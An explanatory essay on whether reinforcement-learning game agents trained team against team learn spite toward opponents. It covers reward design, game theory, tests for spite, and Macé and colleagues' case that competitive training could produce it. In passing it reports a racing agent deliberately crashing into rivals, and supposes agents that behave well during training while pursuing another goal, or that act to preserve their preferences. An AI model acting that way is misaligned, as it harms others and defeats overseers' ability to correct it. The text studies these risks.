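# How team-trained game agents treat their opponents

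## Team-against-team training and the question it raises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. From 2018 onward, research groups at DeepMind, OpenAI and Sony AI applied this method to team games: capture the flag, hide-and-seek, football, the online battle game Dota 2 and motor racing. For the most part, nobody showed the programs how to deal with an opponent. They found their own ways to win by playing a very large number of matches, mostly against one another. Winning usually involves doing things to the other side, such as blocking its path or putting its players out of action for a while. It is less obvious whether the programs learned to do more to their opponents than winning required, and the answer depends a good deal on what "more" means.

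### A game of two against two

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated football game with two jointed humanoid figures on each team. The ball bounces off the edges of the pitch, there are no fouls, and a training match lasts 45 seconds. An *agent* controls each figure. An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and adjusts based on the results. Every 30 milliseconds, it observes the figure's posture and the positions and speeds of the ball and the other players, and sets target positions for the figure's 56 joints.

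An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and it usually allows more than one possible action. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. The program draws its next action from that distribution. A neural network computes the function, and training changes the network's numerical weights.

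The *reward* is the number that scores the result. In the football game it is +1 at the end of a match for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total,

F(π) = E[ Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state of the game at time t and rᵢ(sₜ) is the reward that player i receives in that state. The expectation E averages over chance events and also over the policies of the other three players. So a policy has no score of its own. It has a score beside a certain teammate and against certain opponents, and a style that beats clumsy defenders may fail against good ones.

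Both teammates receive the same +1 or −1, whichever of them scored. This is a *team reward*. The hide-and-seek game of Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, has a strict one: every hider gets +1 while all the hiders are out of sight and −1 as soon as a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the reverse. A team reward gives each player a reason to help the others, but it is a blurred signal, since a player who stood idle while a teammate scored also collects the +1. For Dota 2, Berner and colleagues therefore mixed individual and shared reward. If ρᵢ is what player i earned alone and ρ̄ is the team's average, the player receives

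rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

To train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, OpenAI used a weight τ, called "team spirit", to set how much teammates shared their rewards. At 0 each agent kept its own rewards, and at 1 the whole team shared them equally. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training because lower values gave the agents a clearer signal while they were still learning to fight individually.

Even a player alone on the pitch would have trouble learning from the result of a match. At one decision every 30 milliseconds, a 45-second match contains 1,500 decisions, and the player has to tell the good ones from the bad using a single number at the end. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for intermediate events that tend to lead to a win. In a shooting drill before the full game, Liu and colleagues rewarded players for moving toward the ball. In the full game, the agents learned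 from a weighted sum of such rewards, while a slower outer process adjusted the weights according to how well each agent did in matches.

Reward shaping makes it harder to judge how agents treat their opponents. Berner and colleagues rewarded their Dota 2 agents for gold, experience, damage to enemy buildings and other things, then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each agent's own. Under that rule, an agent benefits immediately from an enemy's setback, whether or not the setback changes who wins. An agent that pursues such setbacks is doing what its designers rewarded, which may not be what winning required. An observer who knows only the rules of the game will miss this difference.

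### Opponents that improve

The easiest source of an opposing team is the agent itself. In *self-play*, an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of it. The Dota 2 agents played their latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the remaining 20%. Playing older versions guards against forgetting, because an agent that trains only against its newest version may forget how to counter a tactic it faced long ago.

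Other groups trained a *population* of separate agents side by side. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents at once and drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from among them, because plain self-play can be unstable. They periodically replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Liu and colleagues drew two agents at random for each football match and cloned both, so each player's teammate was always a copy of itself, while its opponents were usually different agents. Self-play had a different defect in racing, where an agent that had met only its own copies would run into the back of a human's car if the driver braked for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing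 champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, therefore added agents from earlier experiments and the game's own slower computer drivers to the field.

Whatever the source of opponents, they improve, and this changes the task. Suppose one football team learns to shoot from a distance. Opponents that had been doing well by crowding the ball now concede goals, so they have a reason to learn to stand between the ball and the goal. Once they do, long shots stop working and the first team has a reason to discover passing. The learners generate this sequence of challenges for one another by adapting, without anyone designing it. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named such a sequence an *autocurriculum* in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They illustrate it with a solitaire game on a Go board, in which a player places black stones to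 surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the game into Go.

Researchers turned to competition as a source of skill. Leibo and colleagues complained of a "problem problem", meaning that progress needed ever more training environments and people had to build each one by hand. Baker and colleagues similarly argued that a hand-written task takes a lot of work to specify and leaves an agent that has solved it little room to improve. They also considered rewarding agents for novelty, but argued that such methods cope badly as the environment grows more complex. In presenting the hide-and-seek work to a general audience, OpenAI gave the same reason for expecting competition to scale better. A team game also requires cooperation,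 because teammates have to divide the work while the other side tries to spoil it.

Team-against-team training does not guarantee progress. Leibo and colleagues point out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, the learners can cycle through the same strategies forever. When the training does work, it produces behavior that nobody specified. As Baker and colleagues write, "the objective being optimized does not directly incentivize the learned behavior". Researchers cannot infer from a reward of +1 and −1 how a team will treat its opponents, so they have to observe its behavior.

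The main systems in which people have looked are these, dated by publication:

- 2018, capture the flag: Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained teams to seize each other's flags on maps that change from match to match.
- 2019, hide-and-seek: Baker and colleagues at OpenAI set one to three hiders against one to three seekers among movable boxes and ramps.
- 2019, Dota 2: Berner and colleagues at OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of five that must destroy the central building of the enemy base.
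- 2021, simulated football: Liu and colleagues at DeepMind trained the two-a-side players already described.
- 2022, team racing: Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI trained Gran Turismo Sophy, which raced as four cars against four human drivers.

Racing is only loosely an example of team training. The four cars scored points as a team, but in training each car received its own rewards for progress along the track and for passing, and its own penalties for collisions and for leaving the course.

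### Three ways to go beyond what the game demanded

The claim that a team did more to its opponents than the game required can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

It can mean *unneeded harm*, meaning harm to an opponent that does not raise the chance of winning. An example is a football player whose team leads by three goals with a second to go, and who runs across the pitch to knock over an opponent far from the ball. DeepMind's *Capture the Flag* describes a game in which a player can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. Tagging a flag carrier is good play, so it is not unneeded harm. It would be evidence of unneeded harm if agents knocked over or tagged opponents just as often once the result was safe, or if a version of the policy without the behavior won just as often. It would be evidence against it if the win rate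 fell when the behavior was removed, or if agents did it more when it was useful and less when it was not. Watching the agents play is a poor substitute for these comparisons, because a fallen opponent takes time to get up and the benefit may come several seconds later.

Even a clear finding of unneeded harm would be weak evidence about the agent's goals. Training does not discourage an act that leaves the reward unchanged, so a policy that learned to knock opponents over in close matches, where it helps, may well keep doing so in matches it has already won. The unneeded harm could be the result of habit or imperfect training.

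A stronger claim is that the agent has learned to value the opponent's loss as an end rather than as a means to winning. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call this spite, which they define as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences", at least under some conditions. Ordinary matches are nearly useless for detecting spite, because one team's win in the football game is the other's defeat. An agent that wants to win and an agent that wants its opponents to lose therefore have every reason to play the same way.

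Researchers have seen the same difficulty in agents that have no opponents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that had learned to collect keys and open boxes with them. In a new setting, it still collected keys competently, although most of them no longer opened anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces such failures to features that coincide with reward throughout training but not afterwards. An opponent's setbacks might be like the keys, in that they always help during training and an agent may keep pursuing them when they no longer help.

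A test must therefore separate the two. It could place a football player between an opponent it could knock down and a loose ball in front of an open goal, with time to go for only one. An agent that cares about winning would go for the ball. Repeatedly giving up the goal to reach the opponent would be evidence for a learned valuation, and reliably leaving opponents alone whenever harming them would hurt the agent's own prospects would be evidence against it. However, an agent in an unfamiliar situation may just be confused. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) addresses this by requiring in its definition that the agent still have the abilities it would need for the intended goal. If a player can no longer kick straight, missing the ball is not evidence about its goals. There is also no agreed standard for such tests, and Macé and colleagues list developing good tests for spite among the work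 still to do.

Finally, *carry-over* is the persistence of competitive behavior where there is no contest. One test would be to give all four football players a task in which none of them loses when another succeeds, such as moving balls to marked spots. If they still block and barge, and agents that never trained against opponents do not, competitive behavior has carried over. The comparison is needed because untrained humanoids also bump into one another. If the two groups behave alike, or if the barging appears only in situations that resemble a match, the evidence points against carry-over. The test could also measure how long the behavior lasts once the agents start to learn the new task, because a habit that disappears after a little practice matters less than one that persists.

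None of these implies the others. An agent may barge out of habit in a shared task without valuing anyone's loss. More awkwardly, an agent might value its opponents' defeat yet never commit an unneeded act in a match, because the way to defeat them is to play well.

### "Aggressive" and "hostile"

When researchers describe these agents in ordinary words, they are usually referring to something they measured. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), two agents gather apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from play. The paper defines "aggressiveness" as the rate at which an agent uses the beam. Hitting the rival earns no reward, and its only benefit is time alone with the apples. An agent that is aggressive in this sense may therefore only be trying to get more apples.

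In racing, human stewards and test drivers found some versions of Gran Turismo Sophy "much too aggressive", a judgment about how they drove. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) goes further, saying that a week before its first public races the agent was "crashing into opponents on purpose". The purpose is inferred from the recorded crashes. If the rewards at the time penalized a collision less than losing a place, crashing would be a way to get ahead, and the developers did respond by redesigning the rewards. Berner and colleagues likewise could not tell by watching whether an agent planned to attack a tower or was just dealing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds.

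There is some disagreement about how far to push this caution. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review concerned mainly with chatbots, holds that descriptions should not move from observed performance to claims about a mind without adequate evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) acknowledges the danger but finds it increasingly meaningful to ascribe dispositions to AI systems, and warns that more competitive training could select for undesirable ones. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a disposition is a tendency that holds across situations, and one can test for it without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Such a test needs more than one situation, so a high rate of tagging in a game that rewards tagging is not enough to establish a disposition.

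## What a zero-sum team game requires of a player

To judge whether a team did more to its opponents than winning required, we need to know what winning requires. Game theory answers this exactly for *zero-sum games*, in which one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. It gives the result a player can guarantee in such a game. It also shows why we can learn almost nothing from good play about whether a player wants its opponent to suffer.

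### The guarantee

Call the two teams A and B. Each player has a *strategy*, which is the game theorist's word for a policy. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, define a team zero-sum game by a single function u that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Every member of A receives u, and every member of B receives −u. If u_A and u_B are the two teams' payoffs, then in every outcome

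u_A + u_B = 0.

The two-a-side football match fits the definition.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. When each side is a single player, equilibrium play carries a strong guarantee. Let x be A's strategy and y be B's. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

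The left side is the most A can get if B knows A's strategy and makes the best reply. The right side is what A gets if B has to commit first. Because the two are equal, a player loses nothing by revealing its strategy, though it must still hide its next move. The common number is the *value* of the game, and A's equilibrium strategy earns at least that much on average against any opponent. In a game that treats both players alike, the value is 0. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents one learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, calls equilibrium play "perfect defence".

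### What coordination is worth

*The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) notes that if teammates could communicate freely and privately throughout a match, the game would be between two "virtual" players. The minimax guarantee would then still hold. But the simulated footballers each act on their own observations, and when teammates choose separately, the minimax theorem can fail.

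*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) shows this with three pennies. Two teammates and one opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If all three match, the team wins 1 from the opponent, and otherwise nobody gains or loses. Suppose the first teammate shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The team then wins with probability pq if the opponent shows heads and (1 − p)(1 − q) if it shows tails. An opponent that knows p and q will pick the side that gives the team the smaller chance of winning, so the team does best with p = q = 1/2, which guarantees it an average win of 1/4.

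If the teammates instead toss a coin that the opponent can't see and both copy the result, they always match each other. The opponent matches them half the time, so the team secures 1/2. Each teammate still shows heads half the time, as before, so all the extra value comes from the link between their choices.

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the standard solution for a team without the shared coin. The teammates can settle on their strategies x₁, …, xₙ together beforehand, but each must then randomize alone. A *team-maxmin equilibrium* gives them

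max over x₁, …, xₙ of min over y of u_A(x₁, …, xₙ, y),

the best result they can secure against a single adversary that replies as well as possible. In the penny game this is 1/4. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, note that it always exists, is unique except in degenerate cases and is the best Nash equilibrium for the team.

Other equilibria can be far worse for the team. Suppose both teammates always show heads and the opponent always shows tails, so the team wins nothing. If one teammate switches to tails, it no longer matches its partner, and the team still wins nothing. The opponent can't do better either, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the team could have secured 1/4. Basilico and colleagues prove that the ratio between the best and worst equilibria can be infinite even in a game this small. They also prove that, with n players including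 the opponent and m actions each, a team that can synchronize using a shared coin secures at most mⁿ⁻² times as much as one that cannot. The penny game's ratio of 2 is the largest possible for a game of its size.

When both sides are teams of independent players, which side commits first can matter a great deal. Schulman and Vazirani measure this by the gap between a team's payoff when it commits second and when it commits first. With k players per side, two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and +1, the largest possible gap is 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ). This is 0 for single players, 1 for pairs and 1.875 for teams of five, where the payoff range limits any gap to 2. These figures come from games constructed as worst cases, and nobody has measured the gap in Dota 2.

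In the penny game, an opponent that could stop the teammates from seeing their shared coin would cut its expected loss from 1/2 to 1/4. Getting between two defenders or cutting off a pass may help for the same reason, so attacking the other team's coordination can be ordinary good play.

### Finding an equilibrium, or failing to

Even when a team knows that an equilibrium exists, it still has to find one. In a zero-sum game between two players, a computer can do this in time polynomial in the size of the game. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem becomes *PPAD-complete* with two players on each side, even if an approximate equilibrium is enough. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody has a fast general method. Finding an equilibrium in a two-team game is therefore as hard as finding one in a game with no zero-sum structure.

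Some cases in between are easier. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) gives a method for a team facing several adversaries that each pursue their own payoff. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the size of the game and the precision wanted. The paper mentions seekers hunting independent hiders as an application. The hiders that OpenAI trained share a reward, however, so they form a second team, and their game is in the harder class.

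*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that simple self-play can circle an equilibrium without approaching it. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that meets a lot of rock shifts toward paper, then toward scissors, then back to rock. The average of its strategies over time converges, but the latest version, which is often the one people watch, may be anywhere on the circle.

Teams can also get stuck with a lower payoff than they could get by coordinating. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two players on each team, each choosing 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, the first team gets 1. If one of its members switches alone, the team's payoff falls to 0 or −1, depending on which member switches. If both switch together, it rises to 2, but players that improve one at a time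 will never find that move.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictitious Cross-Play*, call such a stopping point a local equilibrium. They construct a game in which a broad family of self-play methods, started at random, misses the global equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the teams grow. To push the main population of policies out of local equilibria, they train a second population solely to beat it. In a simulated football game with eleven players a side, the resulting team beat the programs available at the time in over 94% of matches.

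Xu and colleagues place hide-and-seek, capture the flag and Dota 2 in the same class of game. In these games, a trained team may therefore treat its opponents in ways the game does not require. The behavior could be specific to a local equilibrium, or to one point in a cycle of strategies.

### Safe play and exploitation

Even a perfect equilibrium player may fail to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock averages 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and always playing scissors averages 1/4 − 1/2 = −0.25. The equilibrium strategy averages 0 because it plays all three equally.

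| Strategy | Average per round against the rock-heavy opponent | Average per round against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| An even mixture of the two strategies above | 0.125 | −0.5 |

*Exploitation* means departing from equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes. As the last column shows, this leaves the exploiter vulnerable, because an opponent that notices the exploiter always playing paper can switch to scissors and win every round.

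Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) observe in *Best of Both Worlds* that equilibrium play never profits from an opponent's errors when the equilibrium gives every action some probability, as it does here. In other games it can profit. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, an equilibrium player would win whenever its opponent used it. Equilibrium play gains from such mistakes but doesn't try to exploit the opponent further.

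A player can also exploit an opponent cautiously. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) use a technique for this in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game. It computes a strategy by assuming that the opponent follows its observed habits with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. Against one opponent whose errors were small but spread over many decisions, setting p to 0.5 captured 46% of the available gain with only 6% of the exposure of full exploitation. By comparison, the even mixture in the table captures half the gain with half the exposure. Müller and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a player can limit its expected loss to a constant over any number of rounds and still win an amount proportional to the number of rounds from an opponent with a fixed weakness.

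What a game "requires" depends on whether a team aims to play safely or to win as often as possible against its particular opponents. A team that sends every attack at one weak defender does more than safe play requires, but it may need those attacks to achieve the second aim, in which case they are not unneeded harm. The difference between a team's play and equilibrium play is therefore a poor measure of hostility.

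### Why a match hides motive

Suppose a player on team A cares about the other team's payoff as well as its own. Write what it is trying to maximize as

u_A − λu_B,

where λ (lambda) is the strength of its spite. At λ = 0 it cares only about its own side's payoff, and at λ = 1 a point lost by the opponents matters as much to it as a point gained. Since u_B = −u_A in a zero-sum game,

u_A − λu_B = u_A + λu_A = (1 + λ)u_A.

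The spiteful player maximizes (1 + λ)u_A, which is its own payoff multiplied by a positive number, so any policy that is best for u_A is also best for the spiteful player, against every set of opponents. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the general rule that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant changes neither its best replies nor the game's equilibria. Adding a constant doesn't change them either, so the result also holds in a game whose payoffs always sum to a fixed number other than zero.

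The argument works just as well for goodwill. A player that gives its opponents' payoff a positive weight α (alpha) maximizes

u_A + αu_B = (1 − α)u_A,

and for any α below 1 this is again a positive multiple of u_A. A player with α = 0.9, which cares nearly as much about its opponents as about itself, would still play to win as hard as a spiteful one. At α = 1 it becomes indifferent to the result, and above 1 it tries to lose. Concern for teammates is hidden too, because a player that gives their payoff extra weight only adds another multiple of u_A.

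Watching more matches does not help an observer tell the agents' aims apart, because those aims rank every policy in the same order. The proof assumes that each agent plays as well as possible for its own aim. Two imperfectly trained agents might play differently because the size of a reward can affect how an algorithm learns, but an observer would have no good way to distinguish this from a difference in skill.

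The proof also implies that spite about the score cannot explain harm that changes neither team's payoff. A footballer who knocks over an opponent when the match is already decided gains nothing from it, even with a high λ. The knock would have to come from habit, imperfect training, or a learned preference for something other than the score, such as the sight of a fallen opponent.

### A choice that separates the motives

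To reveal λ, a tester needs a *mixed-motive game*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so their payoffs do not cancel. The tester could offer the agent a single choice between 3 for itself and 3 for the other player, or 2 for itself and 0 for the other. The second option gives the agent 1 less and the other player 3 less.

| Agent | Worth of (3, 3) | Worth of (2, 0) | Choice |
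|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 3 | 2 | (3, 3) |
| Mildly spiteful, λ = 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 | (3, 3) |
| More spiteful, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Partial regard, α = 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | (3, 3) |

A spiteful agent takes the second option when 2 > 3 − 3λ, or λ > 1/3. In general, an agent will give up an amount a to reduce the other player's payoff by b if λ is greater than a/b. A single choice therefore detects only spite above a certain strength. The test is more sensitive when the agent has to give up less. For example, an agent will choose (2.9, 0) over (3, 3) if λ is above 1/30. If the agent gives up nothing, the test fails, because a self-interested agent is indifferent between the options and may pick the harmful one by chance.

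The first choice also doesn't distinguish self-interest from regard for the other player, since both lead to (3, 3). A choice between (3, 0) and (2, 3) would distinguish them, because an agent with α above 1/3 would give up 1 so that the other player gets 3.

The stated payoffs must be all that is at stake. If the agent will meet the same player again, it might choose (2, 0) out of long-term self-interest, to punish the other player and make them more cooperative later. If a prize goes to whoever finishes ahead, (2, 0) is the winning choice.

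### Where training departs from the theory

Training often rewards something other than a clean win or loss, and the details alter what counts as harm beyond the agent's incentives.

If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the margin of victory doesn't affect the reward. When p is the probability of winning and draws are impossible, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Keeping an opponent on the ground adds 0.1 if it raises p from 0.90 to 0.95, so a player still gains by suppressing a team that is losing but could recover. Once p reaches 1, neither another goal nor restraint increases the expected reward.

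A reward given at every step works differently. In hide-and-seek, the hiders score +1 for each step they stay hidden and −1 for each step they are seen, so they gain 2 points for every step on which shutting the seekers away prevents the hiders from being seen. They never reach a point where they have safely won and the incentive stops. The game is still zero-sum, but the score depends on how long the hiders stay hidden, so an observer who thinks only of winners and losers could mistake well-rewarded confinement for excess.

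Side penalties make the game no longer zero-sum, and then λ can affect play. Suppose that when a racing car collides with a rival, it gains 0.3 in the contest for places, the rival loses 0.3, and each receives a penalty of 0.5. A self-interested driver nets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and avoids the collision. The rival nets −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, so a driver with λ = 0.5 values the collision at −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 and collides. At λ = 1 the two penalties cancel and the driver ignores them. A willingness to collide could therefore indicate spite, but only to someone who knows the exact penalties, because a self-interested driver would also collide if the penalty were 0.2.

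Shaped rewards can also make a game non-zero-sum, because two Dota 2 teams can both collect gold at the same time. OpenAI made the rewards for gold, experience and damage zero-sum again by subtracting the enemy team's average reward, which is u_A − λu_B with λ = 1. An agent that kept maximizing this difference when offered (3, 3) or (2, 0) would choose (2, 0), because 2 − 0 is greater than 3 − 3.

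## The argument that competitive training could produce spite

The Dota 2 reward rose whenever the enemy team's rewards fell, which is enough to explain why an agent trained on it might accept a loss to set an opponent back. Macé and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2023, argue more broadly that training could produce agents that want others to lose for its own sake, and that competition is one of the likelier causes. They report no experiments. Their concern is with future AI systems that might come into serious conflict, where spite would make an agent more willing to fight. If a fight would cause each side a loss of 4, an agent with spite of strength λ = 0.5 subtracts half the opponent's loss from its own, leaving 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, and may fight where a self-interested agent would settle. They also expect a preference to last longer than other learned behavior, because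 a capable agent will generally act to preserve what it wants.

### Forms of spite

Spite in their sense, a terminal preference for frustrating others, can take several forms. An agent with *generalized* spite has it towards everyone, so in the football game it would knock over any player. A *vengeful* agent values harm to those it perceives as having wronged it or broken a norm, and would go after the player who had just knocked it down. An agent with *group-specific* spite values harm to members of a particular group, such as the opposing team, and would leave its teammate alone.

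A tester who puts a football agent beside a stranger in a neutral setting might find generalized spite but would miss the other two forms, because the stranger has done nothing to the agent and belongs to no rival team. The definition also excludes punishment that an agent uses only to deter. An agent that knocks down an opponent that took the ball, only to make it keep its distance, is not vengeful, although its behavior may look the same to an observer.

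### How spite could arise

Macé and colleagues describe four ways competitive training could produce spite. In one, spite is a *commitment device*, something that binds an agent to carry out a costly threat. Suppose two agents have 10 points to share. One proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive offer x. A spiteful responder subtracts λ for each point the proposer keeps, so it values the deal at x − λ(10 − x) and rejects anything below 10λ/(1 + λ), which is 3.33 when λ = 0.5. A proposer that knows this has to offer more than a third of the points. Training that rewards the responder for its points will then favor the spiteful version, because it earns more.

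The responder treats spite as an end: it rejects a low offer because it dislikes the proposer's gain, without calculating the effect on future offers. One reader objected in the comments that spite of this kind is a means and therefore not spite. The objection confuses the agent's motive with the reason the preference survives training, which is its effect on offers.

The device works only if others can detect the preference. Macé and colleagues note that in economic models of how preferences evolve, selection doesn't favor caring about other players' payoffs if nobody can observe that an agent cares. The device also has no use in a strictly zero-sum match, because no outcome is bad for both teams and so neither can threaten the other with one. But in racing with collision penalties, both drivers lose by crashing, and rivals may give way to a driver that is known not to mind crashing.

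Agents could also learn spite from people. An agent trained to imitate humans who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it may learn retaliation as a goal. This matters little for teams that learned mostly by playing other programs.

Another possibility is that training produces sensible behavior in familiar situations but harsher behavior in unfamiliar ones, which is a failure of generalization. The essay's example is a *grim trigger*, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then punishing it forever. If the threat works, nobody defects during training, so the punishment never happens and training never moderates it. The agent could then carry out the full punishment the first time another player defects. This too requires a game in which players benefit from cooperating, so it could arise more easily between teammates than between opposing teams.

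### Harm as a proxy for winning

The remaining route bears most directly on team games. If the highest scorer wins, an agent can improve its chance of winning by lowering another agent's score. Macé and colleagues write this chance for agent 1 as P(f₁ = maxᵢ fᵢ), where fᵢ is the performance of agent i. Harm is then a *proxy* for reward, meaning that it accompanies reward in training and an agent might learn to pursue it instead. Macé and colleagues suggest that including many zero-sum games in training could create pressure towards generalized spite, because minimizing the other side's reward in those games is the same as playing well.

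Competitive training would produce spite only if four conditions were met. Training must make harmful acts more common. The policy must have a goal that drives those acts, and that goal must be the opponent's loss rather than the team's win. The goal must also persist when harming the opponent no longer earns reward.

There is good reason to expect harmful acts to become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the general mechanism in a very small model, a policy that is only a table of probabilities. The researchers gave each action a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a trait, which did not affect the reward at all. When the trait was positively correlated with quality, training made it more common, and when the correlation was negative, training made it rarer. They tracked this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology.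 Its selection term is proportional to

Cov(reward, trait),

the covariance between the two, which is positive when actions with more of the trait tend to earn more reward.

The paper's arithmetic also applies to harming opponents, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose a simulated footballer goes for the ball 100 times and knocks an opponent over in 50 of those attempts. It wins the ball in 30 of the 50 attempts with a knockdown and 20 of the 50 without one. Knockdowns therefore occur in half of all attempts but in 60% of the successful ones (30 out of 50). A training method that copied successful attempts in proportion would raise the share of knockdowns from 50% to 60% in one round, even though it rewards only winning the ball.

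There may be no goal behind the knockdowns. A policy could win matches with a reaction that amounts to "lean in when an opponent is close and the ball is loose", even if nothing in the network represents an opponent's loss. Reinforcement can strengthen such a reaction without the network computing what it is for. Macé and colleagues accept that this could defeat their argument. The findings they say would persuade them to give up the work include evidence that networks don't learn proxies based on other agents' satisfaction or frustration, even after extensive training in games where agents' interests partly conflict.

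Even if the policy does contain a goal, the proxy argument has a problem, because spite doesn't change the best play in a zero-sum match. If a spiteful agent and an ordinary one act alike, they collect the same rewards, and the covariance between spite and reward is zero. *Trait Hitchhiking* adds that a trait no action displays can neither rise nor fall, which seems to apply to a spiteful motive that never changes an action. So training on a purely zero-sum game should neither remove spite nor favor it over an ordinary desire to win. This is an inference from the two results, and nobody has tested it on game agents. If it is right, the pressure that Macé and colleagues describe is only a lack of pressure against spite, and something else has to favor spite for it to develop.

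Training might produce spite because spite is easier to learn than other goals that score equally well. *Models Don't Get Reward* warns that training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that would score well. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps that improve the score, and tends to settle in broad regions of fairly good networks that it can reach from many starting points. A goal that a network can represent simply may therefore have an advantage over an equally rewarding one that it can't. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and point to salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour there. A fallen opponent is salient and appears long before the final score, but the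 same is true of a ball rolling towards the goal. Salience therefore gives some reason to think that agents learn to value intermediate events, but hardly any reason to think that they specifically value the ones that hurt opponents.

Another argument is that when a player harms an opponent as a means to something else, training strengthens a motive other than spite. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes training as reinforcing a well-rewarded behavior together with the motivation that produced it, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on. On this account, a player that knocks over a defender to score becomes more inclined to do what scores. Spite would grow only if the player already acted on spite some of the time and was rewarded when it did.

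Finally, an agent could stop harming opponents when harm no longer brings reward. An agent that predicts the results of its actions could leave an opponent alone as soon as it saw no benefit in attacking, while one that only reacts would need more training. If knockdowns later succeed 20 times in 50 and other attempts 30 times in 50, the same calculation as before brings their share down from 50% to 40% in one round. Further training would also weaken a spiteful preference, provided the preference led to knockdowns that reduced reward. But developers commonly stop training a game agent before they show it to anyone, and a reactive policy will then keep whatever habits it had.

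### Predicting the goal from the training

Macé and colleagues acknowledge that little can be predicted about whether training will produce spite. They consider two accounts of how an advanced system might acquire its goals. In one, which they call high path-dependence, early events have lasting effects. The system first acquires a loose set of proxies, such as "harm other agents in these circumstances", and these later turn into a fairly coherent goal. To reduce spite, a developer would have to predict which proxies training will produce and how they will combine. An agent could have many proxies that involve harm and still end up with a goal that doesn't value harm for its own sake.

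In the other picture, low path-dependence, early events in training have no lasting effect, and the result depends only on the quantity that training optimizes and the kinds of solution the network learns most easily. Training that selects the highest scorer could then lead to spite fairly directly, if the agent came to want what the training selects for. But the agent might come to want something else. It might, for instance, learn to behave well during training for the sake of some unrelated goal, and then changing the training games would not change what it wanted. The essay does not settle which picture is correct. Three years later, Brown and Young still start from the premise that no one has a principled understanding of how agents' goals generalize from their training history.

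### One game or many

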